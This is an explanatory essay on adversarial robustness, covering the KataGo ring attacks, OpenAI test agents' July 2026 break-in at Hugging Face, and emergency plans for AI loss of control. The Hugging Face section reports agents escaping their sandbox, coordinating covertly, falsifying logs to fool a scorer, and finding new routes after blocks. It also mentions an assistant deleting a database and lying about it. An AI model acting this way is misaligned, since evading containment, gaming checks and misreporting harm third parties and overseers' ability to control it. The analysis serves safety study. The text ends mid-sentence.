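KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Wins by attacks it had trained on, or by the original attack | Wins by newly trained attackers |
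|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions | 0% | 91% at 512 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 91 percent in the first row comes from an attack in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This attack does not use a ring, and it weakens when KataGo searches more. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this attack and from a new ring attack to KataGo's training. Another attacker, which used a larger ring, then won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo.

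For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. After nine rounds, KataGo defeated all the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. All nine attackers used some version of the ring. Humans see little difference between the versions and can defend against each about equally easily, but KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time.

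The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. Such a network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge a group that loops across a large area. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans with enough search. It also lost to the ring, so the convolutional design cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

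The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker won 97 percent of games against the undefended KataGo, while a new attacker won 65 percent against the version from December 2023. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if somebody found a way to generate many different attacks with much less computing. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while it is under attack. Both studies gave the attacker a fixed target to practise on, and a changing target would be harder to study.

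These win rates apply only to the versions tested. Neither study tested the stronger networks that the KataGo project released in March and April 2026. More years of training on ring positions may have helped those networks.

### Letting the opponent respond

A developer who has repaired a program usually checks it against a list of attacks that worked before. Call this list $T$, and let $A$ again be all the actions open to the opponent. With $L_a(d)$ for the loss that action $a$ causes when the defence is $d$,

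$$\max_{a \in T} L_a(d) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} L_a(d).$$

A fixed test measures how well a system does against known attacks, but its owner needs to know how well it does against an opponent who searches for new ones. The two results can differ greatly because the developer chose the defense after seeing the test. KataGo's first repair won all 1,000 of its test games, and the ring attack then beat it nearly every time. A fixed test is still useful for checking that an old weakness has not returned.

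In an adaptive test, the opponent knows about the defence and searches again for a way to beat it. In recent tests, language models' safeguards were also weaker against attackers who adapt than against a fixed list of attacks.

Even an adaptive test measures only the best attack the tester found. After the nine rounds of training, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker without access to the intermediate versions. It won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, and further training did not help. The attacker from the ninth round won 42 percent even at 65,536 visits, so somebody who had tested only the separate attacker could have wrongly reported that moderate search made the defence nearly complete. A report of an adaptive test should state how much effort went into the attack, because a failed attack that took an afternoon is much weaker evidence than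 one that took a year.

In other games too, a program's ordinary results may be a poor guide to how it performs against an adversary. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) finds that some card-game programs that are closely matched against each other are 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. This opponent was trained only once for each program, so the exact gap is uncertain. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tests programs in a cooking game in which two players work together. One program scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The method for training such partners is meant to exclude those that simply sabotage the work. In another game in the same paper, some ways of training produced programs that kept high scores against such attacks.

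### When there is no opponent

Many programs never face anyone who wants them to fail. The weather does not change in response to a forecast's weaknesses, and a farmer who sorts photographs of his own crops has no reason to deceive the software. For these programs, average accuracy on typical cases is the right measure, and giving up some of it to resist attacks makes them worse.

For years, enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo to practise and to analyse their games, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones does almost no harm to a student reviewing an ordinary game. The rule against early passing might well annoy him, because it makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided. The rule also creates a new weakness, because in some positions whoever moves first loses stones, so passing is the only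 good choice.

Suppose one program is right 99 percent of the time on ordinary cases and 20 percent of the time under attack, while a more robust one manages 97 and 70 percent. If a share $q$ of the cases are attacks, the first program is better when

$$99(1-q) + 20q > 97(1-q) + 70q, \quad\text{or}\quad q < \frac{2}{52} \approx 0.04.$$

If all mistakes are equally bad, a user who expects fewer than one case in 26 to be an attack should choose the first program. These numbers are invented, and $q$ may change. A weakness can go unused because finding it isn't worth the effort, as with the bank customers' careless passwords, but exploiting it takes less effort once somebody publishes the method. After the ring attack became public, other players used it against several leading Go programs, and some found new kinds of ring that KataGo's developers had to add to its training.

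## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

The researchers who beat KataGo deliberately trained an adversary, but in July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, discovered that programs it was testing had acted like adversaries although nobody had asked them to.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are language models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. OpenAI was measuring how well these agents could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, and had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

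### The response from May to September

The first warnings came weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another on a shared server. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

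Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic disabled the shared server. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and installed a clean replacement with the known weakness blocked. OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Six minutes after midnight (UTC), agents were on the internet again. The leaders of the incident response still did not understand that the agents were working together.

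| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source, and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
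| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learns that it has already revoked two of them, and recognises that its agents were probably the intruders |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models that did most of the damage |

The attack had been over for a week when OpenAI recognised it. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. This chronology comes mostly from OpenAI, because the outside researchers who studied the attack did not examine the company's response.

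On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It attributed the pause to both the attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking (OpenAI, 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

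In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, the US senator Blumenthal (2026) alleged that the agents' campaign was wider than the company had disclosed and included hijacking public websites to coordinate. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI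 had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

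Many of these agents had a task that could not be done. In some ExploitGym tasks, the flaw that the agent is supposed to exploit does not allow what the task demands. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that this group made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The ratio

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

means that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

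An agent proves it has succeeded by handing in a "flag", a piece of secret text. Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check how each agent had got its flag and fail any that had cheated. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to steal.

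Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 seemed to be seeking the scorer, and about 30 seemed to be seeking solutions or other agents' records. AI agents classified these motives, and the researchers did not have time to check the results closely, so the split is uncertain. The two motives also overlap, since an agent might want another agent's records for either purpose.

As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get round. The agents could have passed the test by submitting the flags they had calculated. A threat model for Hugging Face might have listed thieves, spies and vandals, but it would probably not have included AI agents trying to find out how their test was graded.

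### An accident that searched

The incident began like an accident, since OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks and nobody told the agents to attack anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His colleague Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents kept to limits even during the break-in. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulating a person. Another held back from steps that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines. But such scruples rarely made much difference, and many agents joined the attack after writing that it was outside their task.

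The agents' behavior then looked like an attack. They found weaknesses the software's makers did not know about, and when OpenAI closed one route to the internet, they found another. They kept going for days and divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. They also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer. About 7 percent of the records the researchers examined contained small tests of such falsification.

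Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI with computer crime. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory. The escapes are similar, but the legal comparison is weaker because Robert Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers. The courts upheld his conviction because he intended that access, even if he did not intend the damage. Nothing published so far suggests that OpenAI's staff intended the access or the damage.

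The sandbox was supposed to make each agent a separate trial. If an agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and a company runs 20,000 of them, two will get out on average. But if those two can post what they found, the number that escape depends on how many others read the post. These figures are invented, but the real agents followed each other similarly. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90 percent soon joined the attack.

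The agents were no more independent as witnesses. The researchers found a handful that considered alerting a human and none that tried. If each of the 1,200 had independently had even a 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so was

$$0.99^{1200} \approx 0.000006,$$

or about 6 in a million. But about 95 percent of them were copies of one model, and they had no obvious way to reach a person. Whatever kept one agent silent probably kept nearly all of them silent. A company that counts on its agents to report each other has a common-cause failure in its alarm system.

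OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls, so that a group of agents would have to get past all of them simultaneously. But if the agents can save their progress and share it, they can defeat the controls one at a time. Suppose there are three controls, and each attempt to defeat one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An attempt that had to defeat all three at once would succeed one time in a billion. Agents that keep their progress would need an average of about 1,000 attempts per control, or 3,000 altogether. Extra controls still help, because each one gives staff another chance to notice and stop the agents.

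### What either playbook would have got right

A safety engineer's rule of stopping when in doubt would have helped most on 27 June, when the alert came, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. A test is easier to stop safely than most of the systems in the earlier cases, because stopping it wastes time and computing but endangers nobody.

The same engineer's usual way of returning to normal would have failed, as it did after the first shutdown at Petro Rabigh. OpenAI's staff replaced the damaged server with a clean one, but two causes of the problem remained. OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when the first message board existed, and agents running that model soon found a new way to build one. The test also still contained the impossible tasks.

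Responders following an intrusion playbook would have handled the restart better, because they would have expected the intruder to come back by another route. They would also have checked where else the intruder had been. In early July, such a search might have uncovered that agents had used strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May.

However, an intrusion playbook is written for an outside attacker whom the defender cannot switch off. OpenAI shut its agents out of the server and then launched tens of thousands more. Nor would such a playbook have led anyone to check whether an attacker described by another company might be their own software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to a system of autonomous agents that seemed to be built on a tool for security research. Eleven days before the disclosure, OpenAI had found its own security-testing agents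 in control of one of its servers, yet it contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim. Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If the two companies had compared records on 17 July, they might have identified the source three days sooner.

Hugging Face followed ordinary intrusion practice, which worked even though no one knew who the intruder was. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The attack had come over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. When staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the intruder's commands, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like hacking. Like the cockpit door, a barrier meant for attackers had blocked people trying to help. Hugging Face did the analysis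 with a freely available model on its own computers instead.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code and limiting what each credential can do. This advice is sound for Hugging Face, which could treat the agents like any other fast intruder, but incomplete for OpenAI, which also decides what its agents learn and whether to run them.

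In response, OpenAI cut off most of the network access that its research programs had used and locked away the model that had led the attack. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The rule would have called for a pause by 12:33 on 19 July, about two hours before agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Its value will depend on how often alerts are false, because staff who repeatedly stop tests unnecessarily may learn to dismiss alerts quickly, as pilots do in spoofed airspace.

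OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably true, because the July agents wrote openly about cheating. But this is a test against a known attack, like the test that KataGo's first repair passed, and later agents may write less openly.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst. This proposal resembles the accident board that Anderson wanted for banks. The July inquiry was a limited version of such an investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed with the researchers on seven questions and could remove unpublished information from the report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

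### Does training create an opponent?

AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, had argued for years about whether they need to think like security engineers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that they do in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). An ordinarily careful designer imagines ways a system could fail and blocks each of them. Yudkowsky thinks this is not enough for a machine that searches a vast number of possible actions for one that scores well, because a capable search will find failures that nobody imagined.

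Yudkowsky wants designers to make safety depend on as few assumptions as possible. For example, a careful designer might encrypt a file of passwords and then have to protect the key. A better one stores only scrambled values that nobody can easily turn back into passwords, so there is no key to steal. On this view, a machine can exploit a flaw without hating anyone, simply because its highest-scoring action happens to use that flaw. Yudkowsky also thinks designers should aim for a system that isn't looking for a way around its safeguards.

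In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the machine learning researcher Quintin Pope replied that computer security is unusually hard because intelligent people are trying to defeat it, which is not true of most engineering. He argued that training shapes a model's aims along with its abilities, so developers face an opponent only if training has already gone wrong. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Pope added that developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a model, but nobody can do the same to a human adversary's brain.

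The two sides disagree about what would turn a machine into an opponent. If training a machine to solve hard problems tends to make it search for ways around its safeguards, every developer of capable systems needs Yudkowsky's outlook. If this happens only when developers mistakenly reward the wrong behaviour, they can look for the mistake and correct it.

The July incident supports Yudkowsky's claim that search can be dangerous without malice. The agents were only trying to get a passing score, but they exploited weaknesses that no one had listed and broke into a company that had nothing to do with the test. Blocking the known weakness delayed them by less than two days. The agents did miss the simplest flaw, which was that nobody was checking how they got their flags, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. OpenAI had also told the agents to hack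 software, removed safeguards and given many of them tasks with no honest solution, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often agents doing office work will do anything similar.

Pope's side can point to the training records, in which OpenAI found that cheating and forbidden probing had increased during training and had been rewarded. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. This looks like a mistake by the people who set the task rather than the work of a hidden enemy. OpenAI could also read the agents' reasoning afterwards and shut the model down, which the engineers at Petro Rabigh could not do to their intruders. In a further experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their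 task. At that rate, about 7 agents would have joined the July attack instead of 700. However, each discovery needed only one agent, and the estimated reduction comes from OpenAI's own tests after the incident.

The training records also suggest that training is somewhat like a contest. When developers block one way of cheating, training can reward the next one that works. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has seen, but it discovered the ones behind the July attack only afterwards. A developer who considers only how a task is usually solved will miss the solution that training goes on to strengthen, even though nobody in this process is an enemy. This is again the difference between the average and the maximum, except that training can strengthen only the actions the model happens to try.

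Pope was right that a model becomes an opponent only if its training has gone wrong, but OpenAI did not know this had happened until its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A sandbox for testing new models has to contain them even when training has gone wrong without the developer knowing, so its designers need to think like security engineers whoever is right about training.

A better test of Pope's view is whether developers can train this behaviour away. OpenAI published its plan for doing so on 26 August, and less than a month later another agent got round a network filter. This is only weak evidence against his view, because it involved a single agent whose model may not yet have received the new training.

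## Emergency plans for loss of control over AI

In July OpenAI could at least switch its agents off, because they ran on computers it controlled. Several groups have written emergency plans for a worse case, called loss of control, in which nobody can easily do that. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its plan on the same definition. No such catastrophe has happened, so the planners borrow from professions that have dealt with real emergencies.

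### Scales, phases and thresholds

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) was an early proposal that drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, because experts in those fields prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing. Terrorists and hackers study a defence and plan around it, while a virus changes without any plan. Later proposals also combine models designed for intelligent adversaries with models designed for threats that don't plan.

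Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for the research institute RAND. They organise their advice into detection, escalation and containment, as emergency managers do. They found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want governments to agree on criteria for detecting loss of control, and AI companies to write and rehearse escalation procedures. They consider ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

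*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes a warning scale. It adapts a Cold War method in which intelligence analysts list the signs of a coming attack and then watch for them. The list for AI has seven signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The scale runs from 0 to 5 and is modelled on military readiness levels, British terrorism alerts and pandemic phases.

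The scale is hard to apply even to a case in the same report. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite orders to change nothing. It then invented more than 4,000 user records and wrongly claimed that the deletion could not be undone, which delayed the recovery. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Their conditions for Level 4, "severe", include strategic concealment, measurable harm, and the presence of three signs in a single case. The deletion of one database seems to meet all three conditions, and the wording does not make clear how many a case must meet.

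The levels also rise only in response to what people observe, so a system can keep them low by concealing its behaviour. Cold War analysts watched for signs that are hard to hide, such as troop build-ups. The nearest equivalents for AI are probably unexplained network connections and unusual requests for access, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also list.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*) borrows from disaster relief. Chinese law divides disaster response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, and a national plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. For the first two phases, Zhang and colleagues propose that each AI company set thresholds in advance. If a test shows that a model has a specified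 dangerous ability, the company must apply a specified safeguard. In an emergency, the company would suspend access to the model, and firms that rent out computing power would cut off its hardware. Afterwards, investigators would hold a no-blame inquiry to encourage staff to speak honestly.

Thresholds set in advance let people make hard decisions while they are calm. An earthquake cannot respond to being measured, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently and stay below the threshold. Its developer may also want it to stay below. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument that developers have so much to lose by pausing that they are tempted to comply only superficially. Unannounced tests by outsiders would help with both problems.

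Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked at how other industries define loss of control and found no definition worth adopting for AI. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended path, and in nuclear engineering a runaway chain reaction or missing radioactive material. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees for AI: a deviation that people can contain fairly easily, a "bounded" loss that does great damage but is still possible to contain, and a "strict" loss that is permanent, such as human extinction. They borrow the principle of least privilege from cybersecurity, which gives a system only the access its task requires.

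Least privilege works against both accidents and adversaries. An agent that cannot write to a database cannot delete it, whether by mistake or on purpose. The protection against accidents matters because Stix and colleagues expect malfunctions to continue even if someone works out how to align AI with its designers' intentions. The weak point is that a capable system might persuade whoever controls its access to grant it more.

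### Breakers for accidents, escalation for adversaries

Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, bases the response on whether the event is accidental or adversarial. He first sets aside cases in which regaining control is impossible, because only earlier preparation could help with those. In the remaining accidental cases, no AI system is trying to escape control. For example, many systems might compete for electricity or money faster than people can follow, until the power grid or a financial market fails. In adversarial cases, an AI system intentionally undermines human control.

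For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically at a set threshold and allow a quick reset. He reasons that accidents come from systems that move too fast or depend too closely on each other, and that they end when somebody separates those systems. Because an adversary adapts and works against the response, officials should authorise increasingly severe measures one step at a time, and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

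| Severity | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system |
| Class 1: serious limits | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems, splitting networks | Cutting networks, denying computing power |
| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

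Containing an adversary does not remove it, and lifting the restrictions too soon restores the conditions in which it escaped. After an accident, staff may only need to disable whatever let the systems coordinate. An adversary, however, might have left dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, with a program that monitors the news for signs that the restrictions are ending. This is speculation, and Gruetzemacher concedes that a model running this way might be extremely slow. But the Petro Rabigh case supports the general concern about returning to normal too soon, because the intruders were still on the network when the refinery restarted.

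He argues that circuit breakers are politically easy to introduce because stock markets and power stations already have them. Escalation needs the kind of authority that governments reserve for national security, and a Class 2 response could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He therefore wants officials to use each class only when they expect the emergency to do about as much damage as the response would. He also recommends reserves of food and power, which would make leaders more willing to act and are useful whatever caused the emergency.

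He defines an adversary by its intent, but he treats adversaries differently from random failures because they adapt. In the July incident nobody had set out to attack, yet the agents found a new route when OpenAI closed the old one, so a breaker with a quick reset would have been the wrong tool. Responders would do better to check whether a system changes its behaviour when they obstruct it, which is also easier to observe than intent.

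The accidental category also includes cases where a society slowly comes to depend on AI until it can no longer manage without it. A circuit breaker is of little use in these cases because the decline takes years and may never cross a threshold, and quickly resetting the system would restore the dependence. Regular practice at working without the system would help more.

Escalating step by step can give an escaped AI system time to spread. One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios is a capable system that has just escaped and has not yet spread. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubles its number of copies every hour and officials need four hours to authorise each of three steps. By the time they take the third step, one copy has become 2¹² = 4,096. A fast measure is the most valuable against such a system, but Gruetzemacher's plan recommends fast measures mainly for accidents.

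### Quick to stop, slow to restart

Gruetzemacher cites reactor trips and stock market halts as models for breakers with a quick reset. Market halts fit that description better than reactor trips do. When a reactor trips, control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent of what it produced at full power. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors tripped as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

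Designers of a reactor trip assume that the danger is in one known place and that operators can manage the reactor after it stops. The first assumption may not hold for an AI system, because a copy may exist elsewhere. The second may also fail if hospitals or power companies rely on the system, since stopping it would then harm people and operators would hesitate to do so. Owners can prepare by tracking where the model can run and by maintaining a simpler way to provide essential services.

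Reactor operators also learned not to rush to restart after a shutdown. On 25 February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, both breakers that should have cut power to the control rods failed to open on an automatic signal. An operator shut the reactor down by hand less than half a minute later. Investigators then found that the same breakers had failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed, because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, and the plant had restarted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission afterwards asked plants to review every unplanned shutdown systematically before restarting, to establish its cause and whether the safety equipment had worked.

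A fast stop followed by a slow restart is a better model for AI than the quick reset, because nobody has to decide at the start whether the cause is a fault or an adversary. An adversary can still wait for the restart, so reviewers have to look for an intruder as well as a fault. Gruetzemacher suggests a good safeguard for power stations: a physical shutdown control that no software can bypass, and a restart that requires two people to authenticate in person.

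He proposes giving robots a permission to operate that expires unless human-controlled equipment keeps renewing it with a cryptographic message. Satellite television pirates kept their cards working by blocking the signal that would have disabled them, but blocking a renewal would only stop the robot. The drawback is that anyone who wants to stop a hospital's robots could easily do so by blocking their renewals.

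### China's two market closures in four days

A market halt gives investors time to think when prices are falling fast. Its designers assume that the threshold for a halt doesn't change how investors behave as prices approach it. That assumption failed badly in China in January 2016.

Under a rule that took effect on 1 January, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5 percent from the previous day's close. If it moved 7 percent, they closed for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index was down 5 percent soon after 1:10 p.m. Within about seven minutes of trading resuming, it was down 7 percent and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January, the first halt came within 15 minutes of the opening, and the market then reopened for less than two minutes. The authorities suspended the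 rule that evening, after four days of trading.

This happened without an adversary. When the index is down 5 percent, an investor who may need his money soon knows that a fall of 2 more percentage points will leave him unable to sell until the next day. He therefore has a reason to sell at once, even if he thinks the price is already too low. Other investors who think the same way also sell, which pushes the index towards the second threshold.

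Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described it in theory in 1994. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market whose investors disagree about what shares are worth. In the model, as the price approaches the threshold, optimists who have borrowed to buy shares have to sell some of them, because they will not be able to sell during the halt. This makes prices swing more sharply and the halt more likely.

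China's securities regulator also mentioned a magnet effect, but it denied that the rule was the main cause of the fall. The denial had some merit, since investors were already worried about the economy and about expected sales by large shareholders, and the market kept falling for weeks after the rule ended. In March 2020, American markets halted on four days after falling 7 percent, but they did not reach the next threshold, 13 percent, on any of those days. An industry group that reviewed those days found little sign of a magnet effect. The wider gap between the American thresholds probably helped, though the two markets also differ in other ways.

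A published threshold for AI could change behaviour in a similar way. A developer whose model is close to a score that would require expensive safeguards might release it early or avoid another test. Customers who expect a shutdown might rush to finish their work, putting more load on a system already in trouble. An adversary could stay just below the threshold.

Planners can reduce the rush by spacing thresholds widely and tightening restrictions gradually, so that nobody gains much by acting just before a threshold is reached. Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to exploit, but then outsiders couldn't check whether the company had obeyed its own rule. An adversary could also look for a secret threshold by taking small steps and watching for a response.

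### Who gives the orders

Firefighters in California developed the Incident Command System after the wildfires of 1970, when agencies that used different terms and radios struggled to work together. One commander sets the aims, each supervisor directs only a few people, and everybody uses the same vocabulary. Responders have since adopted the system for floods, earthquakes and industrial accidents.

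Command procedures designed for fires assume that orders are genuine and that nobody is intercepting the responders' messages. An intelligent adversary might read those messages, forge an order from the commander, or try to persuade someone to relax the restrictions. Intruders at the Petro Rabigh petrochemical complex diverted login codes meant for staff. Responders to an AI incident therefore need communications that the system cannot access, a way to authenticate orders, and a deputy who can take over if the commander is unreachable. Few people should have any contact with the contained system. These precautions slow the response, and an authorized responder who loses a key could be locked out.

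It is often unclear who would be in command. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, says that the US government's AI Action Plan leaves questions about authority open. RAND runs exercises in which participants play a committee of the National Security Council during an acute AI crisis. Such exercises can expose confusion about who decides what. They would be a better test if one team played an adversary that could read some of the committee's messages.

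### When to switch a system back on

Suppose that another day of shutdown costs 1 and would be enough to find and remove any adversary, while restarting with an adversary still present costs 50. If $p$ is the chance that one is present, restarting now costs $50p$ on average. The operators should restart only if

$$50p < 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 0.02.$$

Operators should therefore wait unless the chance of an adversary is below 2 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, restarting at once after each of 100 such incidents would cost 250 in total, while waiting a day each time would cost 100. Waiting is right even though operators will find nothing 95 times out of 100 and may feel foolish.

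The rule holds only if a day's search is certain to find any adversary that is present. If the search has only a probability $d$ of finding one, waiting a day prevents an expected loss of $50pd$ instead of $50p$, so another day is worthwhile only if $pd$ is above 2 percent. The next table assumes a 10 percent initial chance of an adversary and the same $d$ every day.

| Chance that a day's search finds an adversary | Restart if the chance of an adversary is below | Days of searching, if nothing turns up |
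|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 1 |
| 50% | 4% | 2 |
| 10% | 20% | 0 |

In the last row, the adversary hides well and the operators should restart at once, even though restarting is not safe. They accept an expected loss of 5 because searching would reduce it too little to be worthwhile. Hiding can therefore help an adversary outlast a shutdown even when the operators suspect that it is there.

Operators who cannot find an adversary may still be able to remove it by replacing everything it could be hiding in. If replacement costs 4 and always works, it is better than an expected loss of 5. Gruetzemacher notes that replacing networks and computers would give nearly complete confidence that the threat is gone, though he doubts that anyone would do this on a large scale unless the damage was already enormous. A single company can do it much more easily if it keeps clean copies of its software and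 some spare machines.

He also suggests restarting in a "safe mode" with limited functions, which lowers the damage an adversary could do. If that damage fell from 50 to 10 in the calculation, the threshold would rise from 2 percent to 10 percent. Safe mode has to last long enough to be informative, because a patient adversary may behave well until it regains full access.

### Acting before anyone knows

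Responders will usually have to act before they know whether they face an accident or an adversary. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his plan doesn't explain how to tell them apart. He also writes that the response should work even if detection and verification work poorly. This requirement is hard to reconcile with his plan's reliance on verification to choose between a quick reset and long restrictions.

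Evidence that separates the two kinds of event may stop working when an adversary knows about it. Suppose that 1 serious incident in 20 involves an adversary, and that investigators find falsified records in 80 percent of those cases and in 10 percent of accidents. If they find no falsified records, the chance of an adversary is

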